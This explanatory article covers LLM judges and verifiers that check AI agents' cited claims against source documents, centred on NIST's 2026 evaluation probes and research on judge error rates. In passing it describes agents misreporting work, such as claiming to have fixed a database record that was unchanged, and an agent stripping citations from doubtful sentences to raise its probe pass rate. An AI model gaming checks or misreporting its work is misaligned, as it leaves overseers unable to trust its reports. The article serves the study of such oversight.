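# LLM judges as automated probes that check AI agents against a knowledge base

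## What LLM judges, verifiers and knowledge bases are

An evaluation probe is an automated check on the work of an AI agent. It compares something the agent has written or done with trusted material and records a verdict and the reasons for it. The checker is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, applying written criteria. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the idea its present form in spring 2026. Its project page *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from that May, describes probes that compare an agent's factual claims with "a human-curated corpus of reference documents". These probes check outputs, unlike the "linear probes" of interpretability research, which measure a model's internal activations.

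The techniques behind automated probes are older than the name. When NIST announced the work in March 2026, it described an approach that "adapts established techniques such as judges/verifiers" and grounds them in a knowledge base. Much of the evidence on how probes succeed and fail comes from research on those techniques.

### Why an agent's report is hard to check by eye

A chatbot that answers one question produces one text, which a reader can compare with the question. An agent is an LLM that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as search, files or code. For instance, a deep research agent splits a question into parts, finds and reads sources, decides what to look for next, and finally writes a long report with citations. The reader sees the report but little of the work that led to it. If the agent misread a table early on, the wrong figure can appear in the conclusion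 with a citation, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as those around it.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check machine-written biographies and found that even in these short texts, statements near the end were wrong more often than statements near the start. They suggest that this happens because early errors carry forward and because training data mention the facts that open a biography, such as nationality, more often. In the output of Perplexity, a search engine built on an LLM, supported sentences were about as likely to carry a citation (36.0%) as unsupported ones (37.6%).

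Good prose is no sign that an answer is correct, either. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer "why" and "how" questions with sources. The answers read well, but about half were not fully supported by the passages they cited. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the written judgment from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. None passed, and in the paper's words, "fluency and apparent professionalism can mask serious logical errors". The models in all these tests are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but it is still hard for readers to tell whether a well-written answer is correct.

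Some failures can't be detected from an agent's text alone. An agent may report that it corrected a customer's record when the database still holds the old version. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that work which looks complete in the text can conflict with files, database records or the results of running code.

### Judges, verifiers and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another system's output or gives a verdict on it. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged, C is any other material the judge receives, and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what it remembers from training, the judge has only x and C as evidence. An agentic judge gathers more evidence before it decides, for example by opening files, searching or running code.

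The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, who wanted a cheap substitute for human votes on chatbot answers. They described three set-ups, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, grades a single answer, or grades an answer with a reference solution beside it. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Weaker judges were less consistent, and in a separate test two of them preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list 91% of the time.

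Those results concern which answers people prefer. A probe has a narrower task, closer to that of a verifier, which is any automated procedure that decides whether an output meets a stated criterion. A verifier can be a program (such as a unit test that runs code and checks the result), a language model, or a combination of the two. An LLM judge that returns pass or fail on a fixed criterion is therefore one kind of verifier.

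When a language model is the judge, the criterion has to be written down as a rubric. A question such as "Is this a good citation?" leaves the model to supply its own standard. NIST's webinar slides *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026) include a much more specific rubric line, under which the agent must not write "proves" where a source has "suggests".

### Memory, reference answers and source documents

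A judge can compare a claim with three different things, and the choice matters a great deal.

The knowledge base that takes the least work to set up is the judge's own memory. Nobody has to supply any material, and the judge reports whether the claim seems right. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check one model's biographies from memory, it rated 82.1% of the facts as supported, while human checkers put the share at 42.5%. With relevant Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%. Most of its remaining errors were still cases of accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support.

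A reference answer, meaning a known correct answer, helps an LLM judge when a question has only one right answer. On a small set of maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when told to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

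For open-ended writing such as summaries, it is better to compare the output with the source documents, because one article can have many good summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied only the material given to judges, across seven public benchmarks, and found that this mattered more than which of three judges was used, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. A reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source removed most of the benefit of providing the source.

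A judge may not use the reference material it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the correct reference for one that contradicted what the judge had learned in training, and judges still tended to grade from memory. The problem almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's beliefs, which suggests that the judges understood the task but favored memory over the reference when the two conflicted. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o and argues from results with GPT-5.2 that stronger models do not remove the risk. Trusted material is most useful to a probe where it differs from common knowledge, as with a revised dosage or a company's own rule, but those are also the cases where it conflicts with what the judge learned in training.

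The knowledge base is the trusted material, which may be documents, records, rules or a database. A claim is grounded if the knowledge base supports it. A grounded claim can still be false, because the knowledge base may contain errors.

### How researchers learned to check claims one at a time

The distinction between grounding and truth goes back at least to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under its standard, Attributable to Identified Sources, a statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his album "Wonderwall Music", November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, because the listener can work out his age even though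 the passage never mentions it.

The same example shows why a checker cannot test sentences out of context. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until someone specifies who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues require this step before the test. They leave the truth of the statement and the quality of the source to separate checks.

People did the checking in that work, one sentence at a time. But a sentence often mixes right and wrong: Min and colleagues found such a mixture in 40% of ChatGPT's. Their method, FActScore, therefore breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and asks of each whether a chosen knowledge source supports it:

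FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

When human checkers used Wikipedia as the source, biographies by InstructGPT scored 42.5%, those by ChatGPT 58.3% and those by Perplexity 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version.

FActScore rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact counts equally, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting them, but a legal opinion checked against case law would not. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. A writer can also score very well by stating only a few safe facts.

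Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark that evaluates citations with two scores. Citation recall measures whether statements are fully supported. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together imply it, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is meant to detect irrelevant citations. A citation scores 0 if its statement isn't fully supported, or if the cited passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages are enough without it. A smaller language model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, makes these decisions.

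ALCE tested ChatGPT on a set of ambiguous factual questions. When ChatGPT read five passages before answering, its citation recall was 73.6% and its correctness was 40.4%. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, citation recall dropped to 26.7%, while correctness dropped only to 38.3%. This matters for research agents because a system can be correct about as often as before while its citations support far fewer of its statements.

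*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to systems that retrieve documents and then answer from them. An LLM splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the retrieved text, giving a short explanation before each yes or no. Faithfulness is the share of statements that the text supports. Given pairs of answers to questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages, the method picked the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time, compared with 72% for simply asking ChatGPT for a score out of ten. The test was easy, since one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the page, but the gap between the two methods still supports checking statement by statement.

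### Verifiers that train models

NIST draws on a second line of work, from the training of models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to please the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to a simpler scheme. It replaces the reward model with a function v that checks the answer:

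v(x, y) = α if answer y to prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise

*Tulu 3* sets α to 10. Training maximises the average of v minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For school maths problems, the function extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the known solution. For instructions with a checkable constraint, it runs code written for that type of constraint. On the maths test, a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. Adding the old reward model's scores to the verified reward made training noisier.

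Verifiers make mistakes in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and builds corrections for both into the training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions that a database can settle as suitable fields for verifiers, but it overstates their reliability when it counts the "absence of reward model error" as their key advantage.

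In its slides, NIST presents its probes as verifiers of this kind, applied when a model is in use rather than during training. It proposes to "repurpose verifiers to measure any model's factual grounding", so the check produces a measurement instead of a reward. The *Tulu 3* verifier is dependable because it compares two numbers by a fixed rule and gives the same result every time. A probe instead relies on a language model to judge whether a paragraph supports a sentence, so its error rates are the main thing to find out.

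### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers test a judge against gold labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct and usually get from people. In a hypothetical example, an agent's report contains 100 citations. Experts find 80 of them sound and 20 unsupported, and a probe then judges the same 100.

| | Experts: supported | Experts: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe passes | 72 | 6 | 78 |
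| Probe fails | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from this table. Precision, recall and F1 below treat "unsupported" as the class to find.

- The false acceptance rate is the share of bad citations that the probe passes: 6 ÷ 20 = 30%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of good citations that the probe fails: 8 ÷ 80 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of the probe's failures that are really bad: 14 ÷ 22 = 64%.
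- Recall is the share of bad citations that the probe catches: 14 ÷ 20 = 70%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 67%.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected). Probe and experts agree on 86 citations. Two raters with the same pass rates, judging independently, would agree on 66.8% (0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22), so kappa is 0.58.

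Studies differ on which class they compute F1 for. If "supported" is the class to find, the probe in the table has an F1 of 91%. A useless probe that passes everything would score 89% on that version and 0% on the other, with a kappa of 0. Some studies average the F1 of the two classes, which gives the probe in the table 79%. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses F1 to combine ALCE's citation precision and citation recall, so it grades the report and not the judge. "False positive" also varies in meaning. Cai and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, but in a study about detecting errors it means a sound item that the detector flags.

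An LLM judge can make one kind of error much more often than the other. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The judge and the people agreed that 61.2% of the answers were correct and 27.1% were incorrect. Only the judge rejected another 10.8%, and only the judge accepted the remaining 0.9%. Overall agreement was 88.3%, with a false acceptance rate of about 3% and a false rejection rate of 15%. The judge was strict, and often failed answers that were consistent with the facts but short on detail. These figures give a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two human raters.

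Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The probe in the invented table fails 22 citations when 20 are bad, so its estimate for the whole report is close, yet 14 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues found this effect in their automatic checkers. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but it erred mostly by accepting facts it should have rejected, and a weaker model with more balanced errors often came closer to the true overall score. A probe can therefore be good enough to rate an agent but still unreliable for identifying which sentences are wrong. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, without modelling its errors.

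## How the NIST demonstration probes work

The NIST demonstration is an open-source program that writes a research report from a set of documents and checks every citation in it. Its listed author is Michael Majurski of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Version 1.0.0 is dated 26 March 2026 in NIST's public record of the code, *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes*. The laboratory presented the work in a webinar on 7 April and opened a project page on 1 May.

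In slides from 6 March 2026, NIST advertised the webinar as "Building Traceability into Agentic AI Ecosystems Through Measurement Probes". NIST later dropped the word "traceability" from the title, but traceability remained the aim. NIST's announcement describes it as the ability to reconstruct the reasoning, tool use and other evidence behind an agent's decision. The demonstration covers only part of this aim, because its probes compare sentences in a report with the passages they cite.

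### From a question to a cited report

The user supplies a research question and a collection of PDF or Markdown files (Markdown is a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and footnotes). People choose the documents, and the program does not search the web. According to NIST's project page and the code record, it then works in this order:

1. The program divides the documents into chunks, which are short passages.
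2. A language model reads every chunk and decides whether it is relevant to the question.
3. A model writes the report section by section, with numbered footnotes that point to the sources.
4. After each section, three probes judge every citation in it.
5. The program stores the verdicts and the reasons for them in an audit trail beside the report.

The second step is unusual because the model reads every chunk. Many systems that answer from documents use a search index to fetch only the few passages that look most similar to the question. Reading every chunk takes more computation, but a poor search ranking can't exclude a useful passage. The model may still misjudge a chunk and leave it out, and none of the three probes would detect that mistake because they check only passages that the report cites.

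The way a program prepares the documents also limits what a judge can check. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, used a similar first step to turn documents into exam questions for language models. They converted each file to Markdown and treated each section as one chunk, which works well only if the document's author wrote coherent sections. They kept only the text and left out tables, charts and images. A probe that receives documents in this form can't confirm a number that appears only in a chart.

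In the code record, NIST describes the whole sequence as "a programmatic AI pipeline", which suggests that ordinary code, not a model, decides which step comes next. Research agents on the open web make many of these decisions themselves, and the demonstration has no probes for them.

### Why NIST chose deep research

In its webinar slides, NIST gives six reasons for using deep research as the test case:

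- The source documents define which answers are correct.
- Citations connect statements to their sources.
- The task is realistically complex, because the agent has to combine sources and judge their relevance.
- The same pipeline can handle cybersecurity standards, legal documents or scientific papers.
- The ways in which a report can fail are clear.
- A fixed local collection of documents removes web search from the experiment.

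The most convincing reason concerns citations. An agent that cites a passage has already said where its support should be, so the judge can read that one passage instead of the whole collection. This makes the judge's task much smaller than the agent's. Majurski and Matuszek relied on a similar difference in difficulty, since a model with a document in front of it can write a good question about it more easily than another model can answer that question from memory.

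The claim about correct answers is too strong, because the documents can show only whether a statement is grounded in them. Robert Buccigrossi, chief technology officer of the contractor TCG, goes further in his account of the webinar, *A New NIST ITL Project Can Help Build Trust in Federal AI*. He writes that the fixed collection establishes "an absolute ground truth" and that any claim without explicit support in it is an error. NIST's criteria are looser, because they also allow claims that a source clearly implies. A true statement from the agent's training would still fail the check if the documents didn't support it.

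A fixed collection makes errors easier to explain. If the agent had the right passage and still reported it incorrectly, web search was not the cause. But a fixed collection also removes problems that research agents meet in practice, such as unreliable pages, conflicting versions of a document and pages that change after the agent has read them. A low failure rate on a textbook would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same agent performs on the web.

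### What each probe checks

Each probe is an LLM judge with its own rubric. NIST calls the probes "adversarial verifiers", meaning that they look for ways a sentence departs from its source. The slides summarise the three rubrics and link to the full prompts in the public code. Judging by the line numbers in the links, the first two prompts are at most about 38 and 52 lines long. An organisation that wants a different standard can rewrite the prompts.

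**Faithfulness** requires that the source state or clearly imply the claim, and that the sentence not conflict with the cited text. NIST describes this as a test for errors of commission, which are things the writer added. It is close to the "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues.

**Completeness** concerns what the writer left out or changed. The sentence has to keep the source's intent, degree of certainty and important trade-offs. A sentence can repeat a source accurately and still mislead if it omits a serious qualification from the source's next line.

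**Sufficiency** requires the source's evidence to be strong enough to meet the full "burden of proof" for the claim. The report must not present a local finding as a general one. For example, one hospital's experience with a drug may support a statement about that hospital but not about all patients.

The probes require increasingly difficult judgements. For faithfulness, the judge mostly compares two pieces of text. For completeness, it also has to decide which omitted points were important. For sufficiency, it has to decide how much evidence a given kind of claim requires. The cited passage usually doesn't contain that information, so the judge has to rely on the rubric or on what it learned in training. This makes judges more likely to disagree with each other and with human experts.

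### One sentence under three rubrics

The NIST slides show the start of a report on in-memory computing, which keeps a program's data in main memory instead of on disk. gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, wrote the report using only one source, Jean-Claude Franchitti's 2024 OpenStax textbook *Introduction to Computer Science*.

According to the report's second sentence, which cites footnote 2, "this shift" can cut query times from seconds or minutes to milliseconds and increase throughput (the work done per second) "by orders of magnitude". The sentence makes this claim about programs that process a lot of data, and its examples are machine learning on a large scale, high-frequency trading and analytics in real time.

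The passage here is invented to show how the rubrics work. The textbook's actual passage may support the sentence much better.

One retailer's trial suggests that holding data in main memory instead of on disk can cut a sales query from 40 seconds to under one second. Memory costs more per gigabyte than disk, and a power failure erases its contents.

The judge first has to know that "this shift" refers to moving data from disk into memory, which only the previous sentence of the report explains. With that settled, a strict reading of the rubrics gives these results:

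| Probe | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Fail | The passage supports a faster query, and nothing in it conflicts with the sentence. But it contains nothing about throughput, trading or machine learning. |
| Completeness | Fail | The sentence loses the caution of "suggests". It also omits the cost of memory and the loss of data in a power failure. |
| Sufficiency | Fail | One trial of one query at one retailer cannot support a claim about whole classes of applications. |

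The completeness verdict depends partly on how much of the report the judge sees. The sentence before the cited one calls main memory "volatile", meaning that it loses its contents without power. A judge that reads the whole section might count this as a mention of the risk, but a judge that receives only the cited sentence won't see the word.

Smaller changes to the sentence separate the probes more clearly. These three versions all cite the same invented passage:

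| Sentence in the report | Faithfulness | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retailer's trial suggests that using memory can cut a sales query from 40 seconds to under one, but memory costs more and loses its contents in a power failure. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One retailer's trial suggests that using memory can cut a sales query from 40 seconds to under one. | Pass | Fail | Pass |
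| One retailer's trial proves that using memory can cut a sales query from 40 seconds to under one, but memory costs more and loses its contents in a power failure. | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The second version is accurate but leaves out both drawbacks, so only the completeness probe should fail it. The third keeps the drawbacks but changes "suggests" to "proves".

### Overlap between the probes

The "proves" sentence fails all three probes, even though NIST calls them "mutually exclusive" in the code record. Taken literally, that would mean a citation can fail only one. The sentence fails on completeness because the report no longer matches the source's certainty, and NIST lists that exact change of wording under this probe. It fails on faithfulness because a source that only suggests something does not state or clearly imply that it is proven. It fails on sufficiency because a single trial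 doesn't meet the burden of proof for "proves".

NIST may mean that the rubrics have no criteria in common. The record also describes "distinct quality dimensions", and according to the project page, a separate rubric defines each probe so that developers can add new ones without rebuilding the system. That reading fits the criteria in the slides, but an agent could still fail several rubrics because of one mistake.

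Sufficiency overlaps most with faithfulness. When a report inflates a finding, the source usually doesn't imply the inflated version, so both probes should flag it. The sufficiency probe adds to the faithfulness probe when the source itself claims too much. For example, a textbook might assert, without evidence, that in-memory computing always pays for itself. A report that repeats this with a citation is faithful and complete, so a check on grounding alone would pass it, even though the bare assertion is weak support for "always".

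Because the probes overlap, adding up their failures can overstate the number of faulty citations. In a report with 60 citations, the probes might record 9 failures for faithfulness, 12 for completeness and 10 for sufficiency. If the probes really were mutually exclusive, 31 citations would be faulty, but with overlap the number could be anywhere from 12 to 31. A useful summary needs the number of citations that failed at least one probe, along with the results for each probe.

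Three passes are also weaker evidence than they may seem. If the same model acts as all three judges and misunderstands a passage, it will probably misunderstand it each time. For example, if each probe wrongly passes 30% of the citations that should fail all three, then 2.7% of those citations will pass all three when the probes' errors are independent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and 30% will when the probes always make the same errors. Anyone who runs the demonstration can count how often the probes fail the same citation, but they also need expert verdicts to find out how often the probes are wrong together.

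### What the audit trail records

Each verdict includes an explanation of how the source supports the claim or fails to. NIST describes the audit trail as machine-readable, and Buccigrossi reports that it is a file in JSON, a common data format, with scores from 0 to 1. If he is right about the scores, users also have to decide which scores count as failures, and a cut-off of 0.5 could give a very different failure rate from one of 0.8.

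The main benefit is that a person can dispute a verdict. With only an overall score, a reader would have to repeat the whole check to find out what went wrong. A reader who sees each sentence with its source and the judge's explanation can go straight to the doubtful cases. But a language model also writes the explanation, and a judge that has misread a passage can give a plausible explanation for the wrong verdict.

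Buccigrossi argues that such a record gives federal auditors "empirical evidence of data integrity" for the annual reviews that agencies face under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. This claim goes too far because the record is good evidence of what the judge decided, but auditors would also need to know how often the judge is right before treating it as good evidence about the report.

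NIST's larger goal is audit trails that connect an agent's decisions to the documents behind them. That requires a record of the intermediate steps, as a case in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) illustrates. The paper examines deep research systems in which an "orchestrator" agent writes a report from notes by "researcher" agents. One report cited a survey of central banks for information that the researcher's note had credited to a different World Bank document. A faithfulness probe might have flagged the citation, but without the note, nobody could tell that the orchestrator had been given the right source and made the mistake while writing.

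### Running probes during the work or afterwards

NIST allows probes to run either while the agent is working or after it has finished. In the demonstration, they run during the work, after each section.

Running the probes during the work rather than at the end changes the agent's report only if the agent acts on the verdicts. If a probe found a wrong figure in the second section, the agent could correct it before using it again in the conclusion. In its slides, NIST defines probes as tools whose feedback lets an AI correct itself before it finalises its output, but it lists this ability among the next steps, under the heading of turning "static" probes into "dynamic verifiers". Buccigrossi describes this correction loop as if it already worked, with the agent rewriting a passage after a low sufficiency score. NIST's own list of unfinished work is better evidence of whether it does.

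Early checks are a disadvantage for the completeness probe in particular. When it judges the second section, the agent hasn't written the later ones, so the probe can't account for a caveat that will appear in the conclusion. A check on the finished report can use the full text. It can also cover reports by other agents, as long as the cited passages are available, and researchers can compare judges by running several on the same report.

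It is better to run the probes at the end to measure quality, but they have to run earlier to prevent errors. Some projects will want both, but a pass rate is a less reliable measure of quality once an agent has revised its text to satisfy the same judge. Experiments that feed verdicts back to the agent have to deal with this problem.

### How many model calls a report needs

The cost of the pipeline depends mainly on the number of chunks and the number of citations. A rough estimate assumes one model call for each chunk, one for each section the model writes, and one for each citation and probe:

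total calls ≈ c + s + (p × k)

Here c is the number of chunks, s the number of sections, p the number of probes and k the number of citations. The real program may make extra calls for planning or combine several checks in one call, so the formula gives only the approximate size and the way it grows. The numbers of chunks, sections and citations in this table are invented:

| Case | Relevance calls | Writing calls | Probe calls | Total | Share for probes |
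|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chunks, 8 sections, 60 citations | 1,000 | 8 | 180 | 1,188 | 15% |
| Ten times as many chunks, same report | 10,000 | 8 | 180 | 10,188 | 2% |
| 1,000 chunks, report three times as long | 1,000 | 24 | 540 | 1,564 | 35% |
| Probes only, on a finished report | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 | 100% |

The number of probe calls does not depend on the size of the knowledge base, because each citation already points to its source. A large collection is expensive because the program has to read every chunk for relevance again for each new question. An organisation with millions of pages would probably need a search index to narrow them down first, but it would then lose the guarantee that a model has looked at every passage.

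Additional checks require fairly few calls. In the first case, a fourth probe would add 60 calls, and rerunning all three probes after a revision would add 180. Developers could reduce the 180 probe calls to 60 by putting all three rubrics into a single call, but the judge's answer on one rubric might then influence its answers on the others.

An average evaluation run with GPT-4.1 cost Majurski and Matuszek about $16 and used 3.6 million input tokens and 1.1 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each of the 1,188 calls in the first case used 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the total would be about 1.2 million input tokens and 0.24 million output tokens. At the same prices, this would cost between $3.50 and $5.30, mostly for the relevance checks.

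### What citation checks miss

NIST says that probes isolate "every claim the AI makes" and compare it with the cited source. The three probes in the demonstration work on citations, so they skip any claim that has none. For example, the excerpt in NIST's slides has five complete sentences and four citations. The fourth sentence has no footnote, although it makes a technical claim about how modern systems fit large amounts of data into the memory of many connected machines and place it "optimally" across them. The probes would return twelve verdicts on this excerpt, one per probe for each citation, but none about that sentence.

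Agents also lose citations they once had. In another case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a researcher agent's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator paraphrased the content and dropped the citation, which left nothing for a citation probe to judge. Some audits of research agents therefore check uncited claims as well.

This gap creates a bad incentive. If developers compare agents by the share of citations that pass, an agent can improve its score by removing the footnotes from its most doubtful sentences, which makes the report harder to verify. Publishing the pass rate together with the share of factual sentences that have a citation would expose this.

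The faithfulness probe can wrongly fail citations in a sentence that has several sources. Under the rule in NIST's slides, the probe judges each citation against its own source passage. A report might state that one system is faster and cheaper than another, with one citation for the speed and another for the price. If the judge expects each passage to support the whole sentence, both citations fail, although the two passages together support it fully. The citation recall score of Gao and colleagues avoids this by considering all the cited passages together. Splitting the sentence into two claims before the check could also avoid it.

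The completeness probe compares a sentence only with the source it cites, which is a narrower check than the description "anti-cherry-picking" may suggest. An agent could accurately cite a favorable chapter and ignore a later one that lists serious problems, and every citation would still pass. To catch the omission, a future probe could compare the chunks the report cites with all the relevant chunks, which the pipeline already identifies when it tests every chunk for relevance.

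NIST's next steps include probes that would judge the coverage, cohesiveness and justification of whole sections, and an adversarial probe that would try to "poke holes" in claims using the available evidence. NIST also wants to test whether corrections improve the accuracy and grounding of reports, and whether smaller models can support large research agents.

### Checking the probes themselves

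The demonstration shows that a program can judge each citation in a report against three written standards and record its reasons. How often those judgements are correct is still unknown, because the slides, project page and code record contain no error rates or comparisons with human verdicts. NIST called the project "early research" when it announced the webinar and described its current state as a "demonstrator" in the slides. On the project page, NIST presents "fully characterized measurements" of grounding as a possible long-term result of the approach.

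In earlier work, Majurski and Matuszek compared their machine-written exam questions with human-written ones from 12 datasets, which is the kind of comparison the probes still need. Language models' rankings on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and their accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.74. Majurski and Matuszek also used an LLM judge to rate features such as how well each question was grounded in its document, and they described these ratings as "somewhat imprecise".

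A similar test for the probes would have experts apply the same three rubrics to a sample of citations from several reports, without seeing the probes' verdicts, and then compare the two sets of verdicts. It would need to measure a separate error rate for each probe, since a judge that reliably finds invented facts may still be poor at noticing a missing qualification. The sample would also need enough faulty citations. With only five among 100, a single missed one would change the estimated false acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers can add more faulty citations by planting errors in good reports.

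*The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a presentation with figures from as late as July, still lists the project among the laboratory's efforts to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy. Craig Schlenoff heads the NIST division that develops the probes. His slides include results from a different NIST project, on telling machine-written summaries from human ones, but none for the probes. He also notes that no consensus standards for AI agents exist yet. An organisation that adopts the three rubrics today is therefore adopting a research team's working definitions.

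## Verifier designs compared with expert verdicts

NIST's published material on its probes contains no error rates, but other researchers have run several verifiers on the same agent work and compared the results with human verdicts. The verifiers differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some read only the transcript, the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Others read text extracted from the agent's files, or open the files and query databases themselves. Coded checks apply a fixed rule to the final state of a file or application, so they need no language model for the verdict.

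### How an agentic judge reaches a verdict

In the formula ŷ = J(x, C), all the evidence arrives before the judge starts. An agentic judge collects evidence as it goes, and You and colleagues describe it as a loop:

- **Act:** aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ). The judge picks an action a, such as opening a file, by following a policy π that depends on what it knows so far, s.
- **Observe:** oₜ = Ω(aₜ). The action returns a result o, such as the contents of the file.
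- **Update:** sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). The judge adds the result to what it knows.
- **Decide:** ŷ = g(sₙ). After the last step, n, the judge turns what it knows into a verdict.

Suppose a rubric requires a spreadsheet to calculate a fee as 2% of a deal's value. The judge lists the agent's files, opens the workbook and finds the right number in the fee cell. It then checks the cell for a formula and finds that the agent typed in the number instead. The fee won't update if the deal value changes, so the judge marks the criterion as unmet. A judge that checked only the displayed number would probably have passed it.

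The definition requires at least one step that obtains evidence, tests something specific or reconsiders a judgement based on another check. Asking a model for the same overall score five times and taking the majority does not qualify. The policy can be a fixed sequence of steps, or it can choose each step based on the previous result. DREAM, an evaluator for research reports, falls between the two because it writes checks for each report before it starts checking. A probe that receives one sentence with its cited passage and returns a verdict doesn't run the loop.

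A judge that takes more steps can also fail in more ways. You et al. warn that a judge may check the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and still give a verdict that looks well supported.

### 2,464 criteria judged by investment bankers

The most detailed comparison comes from Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. They built BankerVerifierBench from 24 tasks drawn at random from a larger benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. A task takes a banker five hours on average. The agent receives a folder of documents and access to market data and company filings, and must produce spreadsheets, slides or written documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 each did 12 of the tasks.

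Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with 67 to 128 criteria, each judged as met or unmet. Two practising investment bankers opened the agents' files and judged every criterion independently. They agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other verdicts where necessary. According to the final labels, the agents met 66.3% of the criteria.

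Dücker and colleagues compute F1 with "unmet" as the positive class, so a verifier that passes everything scores 0. One that marked everything as unmet would score 0.504, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence that a verifier can tell the two classes apart.

They ran four open-source verifiers on the dataset. They also ran them on a second, unreleased set of 396 criteria from 24 personal tasks, such as managing a calendar or contacting people. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the model behind every verifier:

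| Verifier | Evidence it uses | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Cost of one pass, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Full transcript, no files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, opened in a fixed workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | Files and tools, in steps it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |

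The transcript reader did surprisingly well. Agents usually build spreadsheets by running code that appears in the transcript, so a judge can often work out what a file contains without opening it. AutoRubric was wrong on only 5.9% of criteria about whether a figure had been copied correctly, but on 17.0% of those about fonts, colours and layout, which are hard to judge from code. On the personal tasks, many criteria concern whether a message went out or an appointment exists, and the transcript shows the relevant tool calls.

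For banking documents, Archipelago's extracted text was nearly as good as direct access to the files. On the personal tasks, Archipelago rejected about 80 of the 160 criteria that people had marked as met. Text from changed files is poor evidence of what an agent did in a calendar or messaging service, and a judge that can't find proof of an action may mark the action as not done.

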